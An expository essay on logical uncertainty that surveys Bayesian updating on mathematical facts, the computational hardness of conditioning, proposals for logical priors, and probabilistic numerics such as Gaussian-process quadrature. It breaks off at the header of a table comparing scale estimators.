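# Bayesian Updating on Logical Facts and Its Computational Cost

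## What does it mean to be uncertain about a logical fact?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that proof or computation alone can settle. The usual example is a distant digit of pi, such as the 10^100th decimal digit. The definition of pi fixes this digit, so someone who knows the definition could in principle calculate it without any further observation. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) expects most people to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten. That seems sensible even though no random process produces the digit and, when Yuan wrote, mathematicians had not proved that pi is normal, which would imply that all ten digits appear equally often in the long run.

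The value of that digit is a logical fact, and so is whether some 300-digit number is prime or what a program will print when run. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of the topic, describes the term as uncertainty about computations. An obvious idea is to treat the results of computations the way a Bayesian treats observations, starting from probabilities that are easy to obtain and revising them as harder calculations finish. Explaining why this is difficult requires a little Bayesian vocabulary.

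A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner holds before seeing the evidence in question. If nobody has tested a large number N for divisibility, the prime number theorem suggests a prior probability of about 1/ln N that N is prime, as Yuan notes. For numbers near 10^100, this is roughly 1 in 230.

Conditioning is the Bayesian rule for revising a prior. After we learn B, the new probability of A is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Suppose we do a very short computation, checking the last digit of N, and learn that N is odd. Half of all numbers are odd, and all primes of this size are odd, so the probability that N is prime is now 1/230 divided by 1/2, or 1/115, twice what it was before.

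A reasoner's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability and respect a stated set of logical relations. For example, a coherent reasoner who gives probability 1/10 to "the digit is 7" must give 9/10 to "the digit is not 7" and at least 1/10 to "the digit is odd". A reasoner can be coherent with respect to the few relations it has been given and still violate many others.

Calibration is a matter of track record: among statements given probability p, a fraction of about p are true. A reasoner who gives 10% to "the nth digit of pi is a 7" for a thousand far-out values of n should find about a hundred sevens once somebody does the computing. (A precise version has to say over which collections of statements the count runs, and the computational cost depends on the answer.)

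### Why probability theory leaves no room

The trouble starts with the law that P(A) is at most P(B) whenever A implies B. B can be true with or without A, so P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A). When A implies B, the first term equals P(A), and the second cannot be negative.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, apply this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1+1=2 implies it, because the sum cannot hold without the digit being a 7. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the claim as of 1+1=2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning gives its negation probability 1, and so gives the claim probability 0. Either way, a perfect Bayesian cannot assign the claim a probability of one in ten. This idealisation, in which a reasoner is certain of every logical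 consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience.

Yuan gives the general version for Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers with axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. PA's language can describe what any program does, and whenever a program halts with some output, PA proves that it does. So a claim about a digit of pi can be written as a sentence that PA either proves or refutes. If probabilities treat PA's axioms as certain and give equal values to statements the axioms prove equivalent, every theorem gets probability 1, because it is provably equivalent to a trivial truth.

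A coherent reasoner who starts from PA can still be uncertain about statements that PA leaves open, such as the consistency of PA itself (assuming that PA is consistent). If they later accept that PA is consistent, they will update by dropping every interpretation of the axioms in which it is inconsistent. Thinking a bit longer does not produce this kind of change. Conditioning on a theorem B changes nothing for this reasoner, because P(B) is already 1 and so P(A and B)/P(B) equals P(A).

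Mathematicians seem to do something different. In the discussion under Yuan's essay, David Corfield, who has written on Bayesianism in mathematics, gives an example based on one by George Pólya. You have worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring when the height is zero. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula agreed with it. A correct formula must agree, so the prior probability that yours is right and agrees is 0.5. Suppose the prior probability that it is wrong but agrees anyway is 0.1. Conditioning on the agreement then raises your probability that the formula is right to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

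This is Bayesian updating on a logical fact, and it looks reasonable. An omniscient reasoner could never do it, because it would have known from the start whether the formula was right. The example also depends on the 0.1, which Corfield simply assumed. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same objection to proposals that suspend the law P(A) ≤ P(B) until someone proves that A implies B, since these proposals leave open what the probabilities should be before the proof.

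### Savage's challenge

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, observed in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate the challenge as how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn from "mere thinking and/or computing".

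Bayesians cannot easily drop the requirement of certainty about logical facts, because it is backed by two arguments, which Pettigrew (2020) lists in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. According to the Dutch book argument, incoherent probabilities commit a person to a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The accuracy argument is that for any incoherent set of probabilities, another set is closer to the truth in every possible world. Both arguments apply to the digits of pi. Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that the sixth decimal digit is 2 in every possible state of the world, so a person who sets any other price on that quantity is exposed to a guaranteed loss.

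Yet the bookie can profit just by knowing a logical fact that the other party doesn't. Losing to someone who has done a calculation you haven't is bad luck or bad preparation, and it is hard to see it as irrational in itself. Pettigrew describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and meets Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The student understands the formula but is less than certain of it, then grows more confident as each of the four rows of its truth table comes out true, which looks like good reasoning.

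Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the same point about action. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, the answer is on a note within easy reach. Surely Watson may look at it, but standard theory implies that Watson is already certain of the solution, so even the tiny effort of looking is a waste.

### Good, Hacking and the first answers

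Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. His central idea was that probabilities may change through calculation alone, without new observations. He later called these dynamic probabilities. In chess, for example, the position determines who wins under perfect play, but a player's confidence changes as the analysis gets deeper.

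Good also invented the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who sees all the data and passes on only part of it. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the Stooge to show how someone could learn a digit of pi by ordinary conditioning. Their statistician knows pi only as far as 3.14159. The Stooge inscribes a square in a circle, so that a random point in the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π. The Stooge then draws 10^16 random points and reports how often they hit, without saying what the region is. The statistician therefore treats the hit rate as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with a flat prior. If the reported frequency is 0.63661977236, conditioning puts more than 99.9% probability on the interval from 0.63661971 to 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that the number is 2/π, and so can translate this result into a probability of at least 99.9% that the next digit of pi is 2.

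The trick works only because the Stooge hides a logical relation from the statistician, who otherwise could not be coherently uncertain about the number. Seidenfeld and colleagues also ask how the statistician is supposed to find the right substitute question, and I think the construction gives no general method for doing so.

Ian Hacking answers Savage more directly in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (first published in 1967, and online in 2012). He opens with Savage's remark about the remote digit and proposes that a reasoner be bound only by the implications it has noticed. Pettigrew explains this proposal through the Dutch book argument, according to which it is irrational to accept bets that lose in every possible world. Hacking counts only the personally possible worlds, those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or otherwise. Someone who has never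 met a proof that there are infinitely many primes may still consider possible a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes. If a bet loses in every logically possible world but not in that one, accepting it does not show that the person is irrational.

Pettigrew extends the idea from holding beliefs to changing them. Empirical and logical learning both remove worlds from the same set. Seeing a goat removes the worlds without a goat in front of you, and finishing a truth table removes the worlds where Peirce's law fails. Updating on computed results needs something very close to this. Pettigrew still holds that omniscience is the right standard for an ideal agent with no limits on computation or memory.

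Hacking's proposal does not settle which implications a reasoner ought to notice, and Elga and Rayo show that this gap is awkward to fill. Some implications are so obvious that missing them is a failing. For example, nobody who understands "and" should give "it is sunny and windy" a higher probability than "it is sunny". But requiring reasoners to respect only the obvious implications would still bind them to some that are not obvious, because each line of a long proof can obviously imply the next. Respecting every step means P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ), and therefore P(A₁) ≤ P(Aₙ), however surprising the last line is. Hacking's reasoner escapes this only by failing to notice some of the links.

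Elga and Rayo's own solution is to give one person several coherent sets of probabilities, each available in different circumstances. For example, a crossword solver who can spell "dreamt" may be unable to think of a word ending in "mt". On this account, a person acts on whatever information is accessible at the time, and Watson may look at the note.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also object to Hacking, asking what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent beliefs if the agent decides which possibilities count. They propose measuring how incoherent a reasoner is instead. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) describes a middle course that the philosopher Daniel Garber took in 1983, in which the reasoner is certain of statements that are true by virtue of "and", "or" and "not" alone but can doubt all other implications. The same paper reports that there is no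 agreed solution to the problem of omniscience.

### Three demands

The proposal to update on computed results goes further than Hacking's because it also includes a claim about how much computation is required. Two notions from computer science make that claim precise.

A quantity is computable if a program that always halts can output it, however long the program takes. By this definition, the 10^100th digit of pi is computable.

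A program runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below a fixed power of the length of its input, such as n² or n⁵ steps for an input of n symbols. This is the usual formal stand-in for "tractable". The standard methods for finding the 10^100th digit of pi do not run in polynomial time, because their running time grows with the position itself, while the input that specifies the position is only about a hundred digits long.

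The proposal then makes three demands on a reasoner:

1. Its prior is cheap to compute, ideally in polynomial time.
2. It learns from the results of hard computations by conditioning on them.
3. Its probabilities are calibrated in the meantime, while the hard computations are still unfinished.

A reasoner can easily meet some of these at once. One who assigns a probability of one in ten to each possible value of a far-out digit of pi, and treats the digits as independent, has a prior that takes little compute and will probably be well calibrated. But learning one digit doesn't change this reasoner's probabilities for the others, so conditioning accomplishes little. The hope is to find a prior under which one computed result bears on many open questions, as in the example of the ring and the cone.

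Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties they want a good reasoner to have. The list includes versions of all three demands, though they ask only for a computable method and for conditional probabilities that approximately obey Bayes' theorem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are smaller than the world they reason about, says that the Bayesian approach of putting a prior on mathematics and updating on whatever one proves does not seem to capture mathematical intuition very well, unless one restricts the domain and crafts a sensible prior.

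Even computability, a far weaker requirement than polynomial time, is hard to meet. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of inductive logic to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a "learning machine" could use. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic, and show that the two conditions are in tension. Several natural proposals yield probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define, and therefore no program can compute. The most natural way of weakening those proposals makes the probabilities definable but still uncomputable.

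## Why is a simple prior not enough to make updating cheap?

Suppose a reasoner cares about n programs, each of which prints either yes or no, and has run none of them. The reasoner gives each possible output probability 1/2, independently of the other programs' outputs. This prior takes almost no computation, since any complete list of n outputs has probability 1/2^n. Then somebody proves a theorem that connects the outputs, and the reasoner wants to condition on it.

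Let the theorem, F, be a series of clauses that must all hold. Each clause links three outputs by "or", as in "program 4 prints yes, or program 9 prints no, or program 20 prints yes". All 2^n lists of outputs start out equally probable, so conditioning on F deletes the lists that violate it and shares the probability equally among the rest. The new probability of an output is therefore a ratio of two counts:

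P(program 1 prints yes | F) = (number of lists that satisfy F and have yes for program 1) / (number of lists that satisfy F)

In an example with three programs, let a, b and c mean that the first, second and third program prints yes, and let F consist of the clauses "a or b or c", "a or b or not c" and "a or not b or c". Each clause excludes a different one of the eight possible lists of outputs, which leaves the four in which a is true and the one in which a is false but b and c are true. So the probability of a rises from 1/2 to 4/5, and those of b and c rise to 3/5. The outputs also stop being independent, so one number per program no longer describes what the reasoner believes. For example, b and c are both true in two of the five remaining lists, or 40%, whereas independence would give 36%.

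With 300 programs there are 2^300 lists, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 6 × 10^64 years. Real software avoids checking the lists one at a time and can handle many formulas far larger than this. The important question is whether any method is fast on all formulas.

### How hard the counting is

P(F) is above zero exactly when some list satisfies F, and deciding whether such a list exists is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can confirm a yes in polynomial time if given the right hint, which here is a list that satisfies F. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time method for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP.

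Computing the posterior exactly is #P-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the valid hints for any problem in NP. Every surviving list has a posterior probability of 1 divided by the number of survivors. By the chain rule, this probability is also a product of n conditional probabilities, each of them a posterior of the same kind, so a fast method for posteriors would give the number of survivors. In the small example, consider the list where a, b and c are all true. The probability of a is 4/5, the probability of b given a is 1/2, and the probability of c given both is 1/2. The product is 1/5, so there are five survivors.

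If every clause links only two outputs, a program can quickly check whether any list satisfies them all, but Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the lists that do is still #P-hard.

Gregory Cooper used essentially this construction in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990). A Bayesian network compactly describes a prior by specifying how each variable's probability depends on a few others. Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) by encoding formulas with three-variable clauses as networks.

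### Why approximation does not remove the worst case

A reasoner that needs only an estimate can draw lists at random, discard those that violate F, and see how often program 1 prints yes in the rest. This works well when F is probable. But if only one list in 2^300 satisfies F, the reasoner will need about 2 × 10^90 draws to find one it can keep.

Cleverer methods exist, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby (1993) showed in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed maximum error below 1/2 on every posterior, unless P equals NP (P being the class of yes-or-no problems that programs can solve in polynomial time). An algorithm that always answers "1/2" already guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

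A small construction makes this plausible. Take any formula F whose satisfiability is in doubt, and add eleven new variables, one called w and ten spares. Let G be the statement "either w is true and F holds, or w and all the other variables are false". If nothing satisfies F, then w must be false given G, so its posterior is 0. If some list satisfies F, the ten spares can take any values alongside it, which makes at least 1,024 lists with w true against a single list with w false. The posterior of w is then at least 1024/1025. Anyone who could estimate it to within 0.49 could tell the two cases apart, and so would know whether F is satisfiable. (A few helper variables turn G into clauses of at most three variables without changing the counts.)

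The construction also shows that updating can be hard even when the reasoner knows that the theorem's probability is above zero. A reasoner knows this about any proven theorem, because the theorem is true. G always has at least one satisfying list, so its probability is above zero too, and its posteriors are still hard to compute.

Dan Roth (1996) went further in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showing that even estimating the number of satisfying lists is NP-hard. This holds even for formulas with two variables per clause and no negations, which can be satisfied by making every variable true, and even when the estimate may be off by a factor of 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε above zero. That tolerance is nearly as large as the range of possible answers.

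These limits on fast algorithms assume that P differs from NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. If P equaled NP, deciding satisfiability and approximating posteriors would both take polynomial time, though exact counting might not. The limits also concern the worst case. The difficulty of typical formulas is a separate question, which matters for how much computation calibration requires.

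The posteriors can be hard to compute because the prior is easy to compute only for simple statements. P(F) is itself a prior probability, and it equals the number of satisfying lists divided by 2^n. If a reasoner could quickly compute the prior of every compound statement, conditioning would take one division. This is possible with a dogmatic prior. For example, someone who is certain that every program prints yes can evaluate any formula quickly, but cannot condition on a theorem that says otherwise. A prior that respects "and", "or" and "not" and gives every satisfiable formula nonzero probability cannot be computed exactly in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

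### Full coherence with arithmetic

So far the reasoner has only had to respect "and", "or" and "not". Coherence with Peano arithmetic (PA) requires much more, because every sentence that PA proves must get probability 1 and every sentence that PA refutes must get 0. No program can compute such a prior, even if P equals NP.

To see why, suppose a program Q could compute the prior, even if only to within 1/4. Q's estimate would be at least 3/4 for every provable sentence and at most 1/4 for every refutable one. Let D be a program that contains a copy of Q and can refer to its own source code, which a standard trick allows. D runs Q on the sentence "D prints 1". If the estimate is above 1/2, D prints 0, and otherwise it prints 1.

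Suppose D prints 0. PA proves the output of any computation that halts, so it proves that D prints 0 and refutes "D prints 1". Q's estimate for "D prints 1" must then be at most 1/4, but D prints 0 only if that estimate is above 1/2. Now suppose D prints 1. Then PA proves "D prints 1", so the estimate must be at least 3/4, but D prints 1 only if it is 1/2 or less. Both cases are contradictory, so Q cannot exist.

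The argument needs separation because a coherent prior may give probability 1 to sentences that PA leaves open, as well as to theorems. The fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems is therefore not enough.

Even if a reasoner had a fully coherent prior, the prior would be useless for learning from computation. The reasoner would be logically omniscient, and so already certain of the output of every program that halts. This problem is separate from uncomputability. A faster computer would not help, because the reasoner would have no uncertainty left to remove.

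### Conditioning a universal prior on numbered sentences

Several early proposals tried to get a good logical prior from the theory of sequence prediction. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, treats a sequence of bits as the output of a general-purpose computer whose program is chosen by coin flips. The prior probability of a string is the chance that the output begins with that string. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 1/2^k, so sequences with short programs get most of the weight. The resulting predictor eventually does about as well as any computable one.

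One can apply this to logic by numbering all sentences, letting the Nth bit be 1 if sentence N is true, and conditioning on the bits for the sentences accepted so far. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, describes this as the obvious approach and finds two problems. First, the prior does not encode that the bits stand for sentences, so after conditioning on A it still gives not-A some probability. Second, the programs in the mixture print their bits in order, but proofs are found in no particular order, and no program can determine in general when to stop waiting for a proof of sentence 40 and go on to sentence 41.

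One could let programs print bits in any order, as pairs of a position and a value. A program may then print "(40, 1)" and later "(40, 0)", giving bit 40 two different values. Demski compares ways of handling such conflicts. Using the latest value printed for each position gives the richest set of hypotheses, but no program can even approximate the resulting prior.

*Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018) argued that the naive approach might work anyway. It proposed searching PA's proofs in order of length and conditioning on the Nth bit whenever a proof settled sentence N. The universal prior would supposedly learn every computable regularity, including "if A and A → B are provable, then so is B", and so predict sentences long before the proof search settled them. Vanessa Kosoy replied that the known theorems about the universal prior cover only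 predicting the next bit from all earlier ones, not general relationships between bits. cousin_it then withdrew the claim and gave a counterexample to the intuition behind it.

Suppose a reasoner gives half its prior to the theory that the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd ones are coin flips, and half to the same theory with odd and even swapped. If every bit turns out to be 0, each theory's likelihood halves at every bit that is a coin flip under that theory, so neither pulls ahead for good. The probability that all even-numbered bits are 0 alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 forever, although every bit seen agrees with it. Just before each even-numbered bit, the reasoner assigns a probability of only 2/3 to 0, even though the bit is always 0. cousin_it would have been surprised to see this happen with the universal prior and computable hypotheses, but had no proof that it doesn't.

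Scott Garrabrant raised a broader worry in the same discussion. In his example, the even-numbered bits are all 1, no program can predict the odd ones, and the mixture includes an uncomputable hypothesis that gets every odd bit right. That hypothesis gains weight until it dominates the mixture, and it can then assign 90% probability to a 0 on the next even bit. The mistake cuts its weight by a factor of ten relative to a hypothesis that is right about the even bits and treats the odd ones as coin flips, but four more odd bits are enough to make up the loss. This can happen only if the true sequence has probability zero under the original prior. Garrabrant argued that logic is such a case, because no hypothesis in the mixture predicts it in full.

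Wei Dai had a more practical objection. A short program can search all proofs up to length 10^100, print the right bit for each sentence it settles, and flip a coin for the rest. It would correctly predict every theorem that anyone could ever use to update the prior, so the posterior would consist almost entirely of programs like it. Such programs don't help someone who wants probabilities before doing the search.

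The universal prior penalizes programs for their length but not their running time. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* notes that because a short program prints all the digits of pi, a powerful universal inductor already assigns good probabilities to late digits, even without any mention of PA. A reasoner with this prior therefore can't stay uncertain about a distant digit for long, which is the same problem that full coherence had.

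Limiting the running time reduces the computation but can produce wrong probabilities. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) imagines a function f whose nth value, 0 or 1, takes about 2^n steps to compute. A faster method can do no better than to give each value a 1/3 probability of being 1. The predictor has to predict a sequence of bits built from f. Each even-numbered bit m is f(m), and bit 2k+1 is 1 if exactly one of f(2k+1) and f(10^k) is 1. The predictor has only m² steps for bit m, far too few to compute f(m), so the right probability of a 1 is 1/3 for even bits and 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 for odd ones.

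But by the time a program in the mixture reaches bit 10^k, it has enough steps to compute f(2k+1). Together with the program's earlier guess about bit 2k+1, this value determines what bit 10^k would have to be. A program that uses the implied value needs only one correct guess to get both bits right, whereas one that guesses again needs two. The consistent programs therefore outweigh the others, so the mixture in effect treats an earlier, uninformed guess as evidence and gives bit 10^k a probability of 4/9 or 5/9 when the right answer is 1/3.

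### Drawing a theory at random

Demski's own proposal builds logic into the prior. It draws sentences one after another, without end, from a simple random grammar that favours short ones, and keeps each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the collection. For example, if the grammar produces A twice as often as not-A and no other sentence bears on the matter, A has probability 2/3, because whichever comes up first excludes the other.

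Demski proves that these probabilities obey the laws of probability and respect all of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent collection, so the process eventually draws and keeps it, which gives it probability 1. If A implies B, no collection that contains A can exclude B, so B is at least as probable as A.

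The consistency check makes even a simple prior hard to compute. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that the prior in its true form needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program ever stops. Demski gives a procedure that doesn't need one. It builds random collections of sentences as before, but spends only t steps looking for a contradiction after adding each sentence, and removes that sentence if it finds one. Once the collection contains A or not-A, the procedure records which, raises t and starts again. Any contradiction takes a finite time to find, so inconsistent collections become rare as t grows. The recorded frequency of A therefore approaches its true probability, but there is no bound on how long this takes.

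While t is small, the procedure can be uncertain about theorems. If the proof of X is too long to find in the time allowed, the procedure treats X like an unprovable sentence, and X's probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. Demski expects that a provable generalisation would still tend to gain probability as more of its instances turned out to be true, though he says making this precise needs further assumptions.

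This is close to what one wants from logical uncertainty, but it comes from the unfinished approximation. The prior itself gives the theorem probability 1 throughout, and the laws of probability that Demski proves for it do not bind the estimates along the way. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show how weak a guarantee about the limit is. A method could give 100% both to "this program returns 0 on input 7" and to "it returns 1 on input 7" right up to the moment it finishes the computation, and still converge to coherent beliefs. (One later variant of Demski's prior, which *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes, demands only propositional consistency.)

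### Learning generalisations from instances

Demski concedes that, under his prior, the probability of a true generalisation need not approach 1 as we see more and more of its instances. Many people would like a prior to guarantee this convergence, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) made it central.

"All ravens are black" implies that the first n ravens are black, so its probability after n black ravens is its prior probability divided by the prior probability that the first n are black. If the generalisation has a prior of 0.1 and the prior probability that the first n are black falls towards 0.1 as n grows, the ratio tends to 1 and the reasoner becomes convinced. If that probability levels off at 0.4 instead, the reasoner's confidence never exceeds 25%.

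A prior must therefore meet two conditions to confirm a generalisation. First, the probability that every x has the property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n cases have it. Logicians call this the Gaifman condition. Second, the generalisation must start with a probability above zero. Hutter and colleagues name the second condition after Cournot and apply it to every sentence that is true in some "separating" model, roughly one where the language has names for enough objects to show any difference between two functions. They prove that a prior can confirm every generalisation that has such a model if and only if it meets both conditions.

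A prior of independent even odds prevents a reasoner from generalising from examples. If each raven is black with probability 1/2 whatever the others are like, the next raven still has a 1/2 chance of being black after the reasoner has seen a million black ones. The reasoner also still gives probability zero to the claim that all ravens are black. The simple prior over n programs has the same weakness, because running some of the programs gives no evidence about the rest.

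Hutter and colleagues then construct a prior that meets both conditions. They list all sentences that have a separating model, choose one such model for each, and give the ith choice a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. This proves that such priors exist, but no program can carry out the construction, because it would have to determine which sentences have separating models. For this reason, they call the reasoning agent they sketch "fictitious", and they leave open how to approximate it.

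In July 2013, Demski wrote that no distribution that a program can approximate satisfies the unrestricted Gaifman condition. He was answering Laurent (2013) in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a mailing-list thread about Hutter's work. Demski had considered adding a similar condition to his own prior, until Will Sawin showed that this had bad consequences.

*New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a theorem by Sawin and Demski about two kinds of sentence. A Π1 sentence says that every number passes some check that a program can complete. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π2 sentence says that for every number n there is a number m such that n and m together pass such a check, as in "for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n". If a reasoner's probabilities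 tend to 1 on every true Π1 sentence and meet some modest coherence requirements, then in the limit they are arbitrarily low on some short, true Π2 sentences.

A self-referring sentence shows how this can happen. Suppose a program produces a sequence of probability estimates for every sentence, and let S be the sentence "infinitely many of the program's estimates for S are below 1%". S is a Π2 sentence because it means that for every stage there is a later stage with an estimate below 1%. If S is false, there is a stage N after which every estimate for S is at least 1%. For that N, this is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability tends to 1. But it implies not-S, so the estimates for S must tend to 0, which is a contradiction. So S is true, its estimates fall below 1% infinitely often, and if they converge, their limit is at most 1%.

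No method can therefore combine a computable approximation, a weak form of coherence in the limit, open-mindedness about unproven sentences and certainty in the limit about generalisations, as Garrabrant and colleagues explain in their list of desirable properties. Their own method gives up the last, which seems the right one to drop because the others are closer to what a limited reasoner needs.

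### How far from computable?

Mercier and colleagues prove that if a prior is coherent with PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition for the whole numbers, it must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. This includes sentences that PA cannot settle.

The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers ("every" and "some") in a sentence. Take a sentence that says some number passes a checkable test. If it is true, PA proves it, so it has probability 1. If it is false, PA refutes it for each number, so the probability that any of finitely many numbers passes is zero. By the Gaifman condition, the whole sentence then has probability zero too. The same step handles sentences with more quantifiers, so the prior gives probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly those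 sentences, so such a prior is not definable in arithmetic, let alone computable.

The condition is also easy to assume by accident. Mercier and colleagues show that it follows if every model considered contains only named objects, such as 0, 1 and 2. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, who made that assumption in 1982, avoided undefinability by requiring probabilities to be definable only for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language.

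It helps to drop the condition and require only that the prior be coherent with what PA proves. One can go through all sentences in order, adding each to PA's theorems unless PA and the earlier choices refute it, in which case one adds its negation. This produces a complete, consistent theory, and assigning probability 1 to its members and 0 to everything else gives a coherent prior. Conditioning does not change a prior made only of zeros and ones, so Mercier and colleagues build several such theories from different empirical starting assumptions and take a weighted average of the resulting priors. Conditioning on empirical evidence then shifts the weights, although theorems of PA still have probability 1 from the start.

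These priors are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to each probability. But there is no way to tell from its output how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues regard such a definition as no better in practice than no definition at all. They contrast it with large-sample statistics, which also relies on limits but often has known rates of convergence.

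They also prove that one can't do better while keeping full coherence with PA. Given a program for the prior, one could again go through the sentences in order, choosing each sentence or its negation so that all the choices so far have positive joint probability. At least one choice always works, and a search will find it. This procedure would compute a complete and consistent extension of PA, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Their result also excludes priors that a program can only approximate from below, or only from above.

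A prior that ignored logical relations altogether would be computable, but Mercier and colleagues think this would remove the reason for using a logical language. One compromise they suggest is to require the reasoner to be certain of B only after learning both A and "A implies B".

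## Where is updating on computed results already cheap?

For some mathematical quantities, such as integrals, the solutions of large systems of equations and the outputs of slow simulations, conditioning on computed results takes only routine linear algebra. These quantities are fully determined but can take a lot of computation to find. Researchers in probabilistic numerics start with a probability distribution over the answer and condition it on the numbers the computer produces along the way.

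Someone integrating a function numerically has seen only finitely many of its values, so the integral remains uncertain, as Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) point out in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*. Treating numerical problems this way may go back to Poincaré. Oates and Sullivan (2019) highlight the parallel work of Sul'din and Larkin in the 1960s in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*.

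### How conditioning becomes linear algebra

The usual prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the function's values at any finite set of points jointly follow a normal distribution. The expected value at each point and the covariance between the values at each pair of points define the process. The covariance determines how much learning one value should change the estimate of another.

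Suppose we want to integrate f(x) = x² from 0 to 1 but can only evaluate f at chosen points. The true answer is 1/3. A simple prior for f is Brownian motion, a random path that starts at 0 and whose change over any interval has mean 0 and variance equal to the interval's length. Changes over non-overlapping intervals are independent, so the covariance between f(x) and f(x') is the smaller of x and x'.

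Under this prior, f(1) has variance 1, the integral has variance 1/3, and the covariance between them is 1/2. Now the computer reports that f(1) = 1. For jointly normal quantities, conditioning gives:

new mean of the integral = 0 + (1/2)/1 × (1 − 0) = 1/2

new variance of the integral = 1/3 − (1/2)²/1 = 1/12

The new mean is the area under a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The standard deviation is the square root of 1/12, or about 0.29, and the actual error is 1/6.

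With n evaluations, the same rule requires solving n linear equations in n unknowns. Standard methods take about n³ operations, so doubling the number of evaluations multiplies the work by about eight. This can be slow, but the time is polynomial for every set of data, whereas no known method is fast on every theorem about the outputs of n programs.

In *Bayesian Quadrature*, a survey of this approach to integration, Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026) point out that the equations become nearly redundant if the prior favours very smooth functions and the points are close together. Rounding errors can then ruin the solution. The common remedy is to add a small constant to each variance, which stabilises the calculation but limits its accuracy.

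### The trapezoid rule with an error bar

With more evaluations, the posterior mean of f under the Brownian prior joins neighbouring points by straight lines, so the estimate of the integral is the trapezoid rule. Its posterior variance is the sum of the cubed step lengths divided by 12. On the interval from 0 to 1 there are 1/h steps of length h, so the variance is h²/12 and the standard deviation is h/√12.

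For x², the reasoner learns quickly but remains far too uncertain. The trapezoid rule's actual error is h²/6. With ten steps, the error is about 0.0017 and the stated standard deviation is 0.029, 17 times as large. With a hundred steps, they are about 0.000017 and 0.0029, a ratio of about 170.

The posterior variance depends only on where we evaluated the function, so any other function evaluated at the same points would get the same error bar. To make the error bar depend on the function's values, we can multiply the prior variance by a scale factor and estimate that factor from the data. This leaves the trapezoid estimate unchanged.

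The most popular way of fitting the scale is maximum likelihood, which picks the scale that makes the observed values most probable. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation*, compare it with leave-one-out cross-validation. This method hides each value in turn, predicts it from the others, and sets the scale so that the squared prediction errors match the stated variances on average. They also propose interior cross-validation, which leaves out the two end points because they are harder to predict. Applying all three methods to x² gives these results:

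| How the scale is set | Stated standard deviation, 10 steps | Ratio to actual error | Stated standard deviation, 100 steps | Ratio to actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
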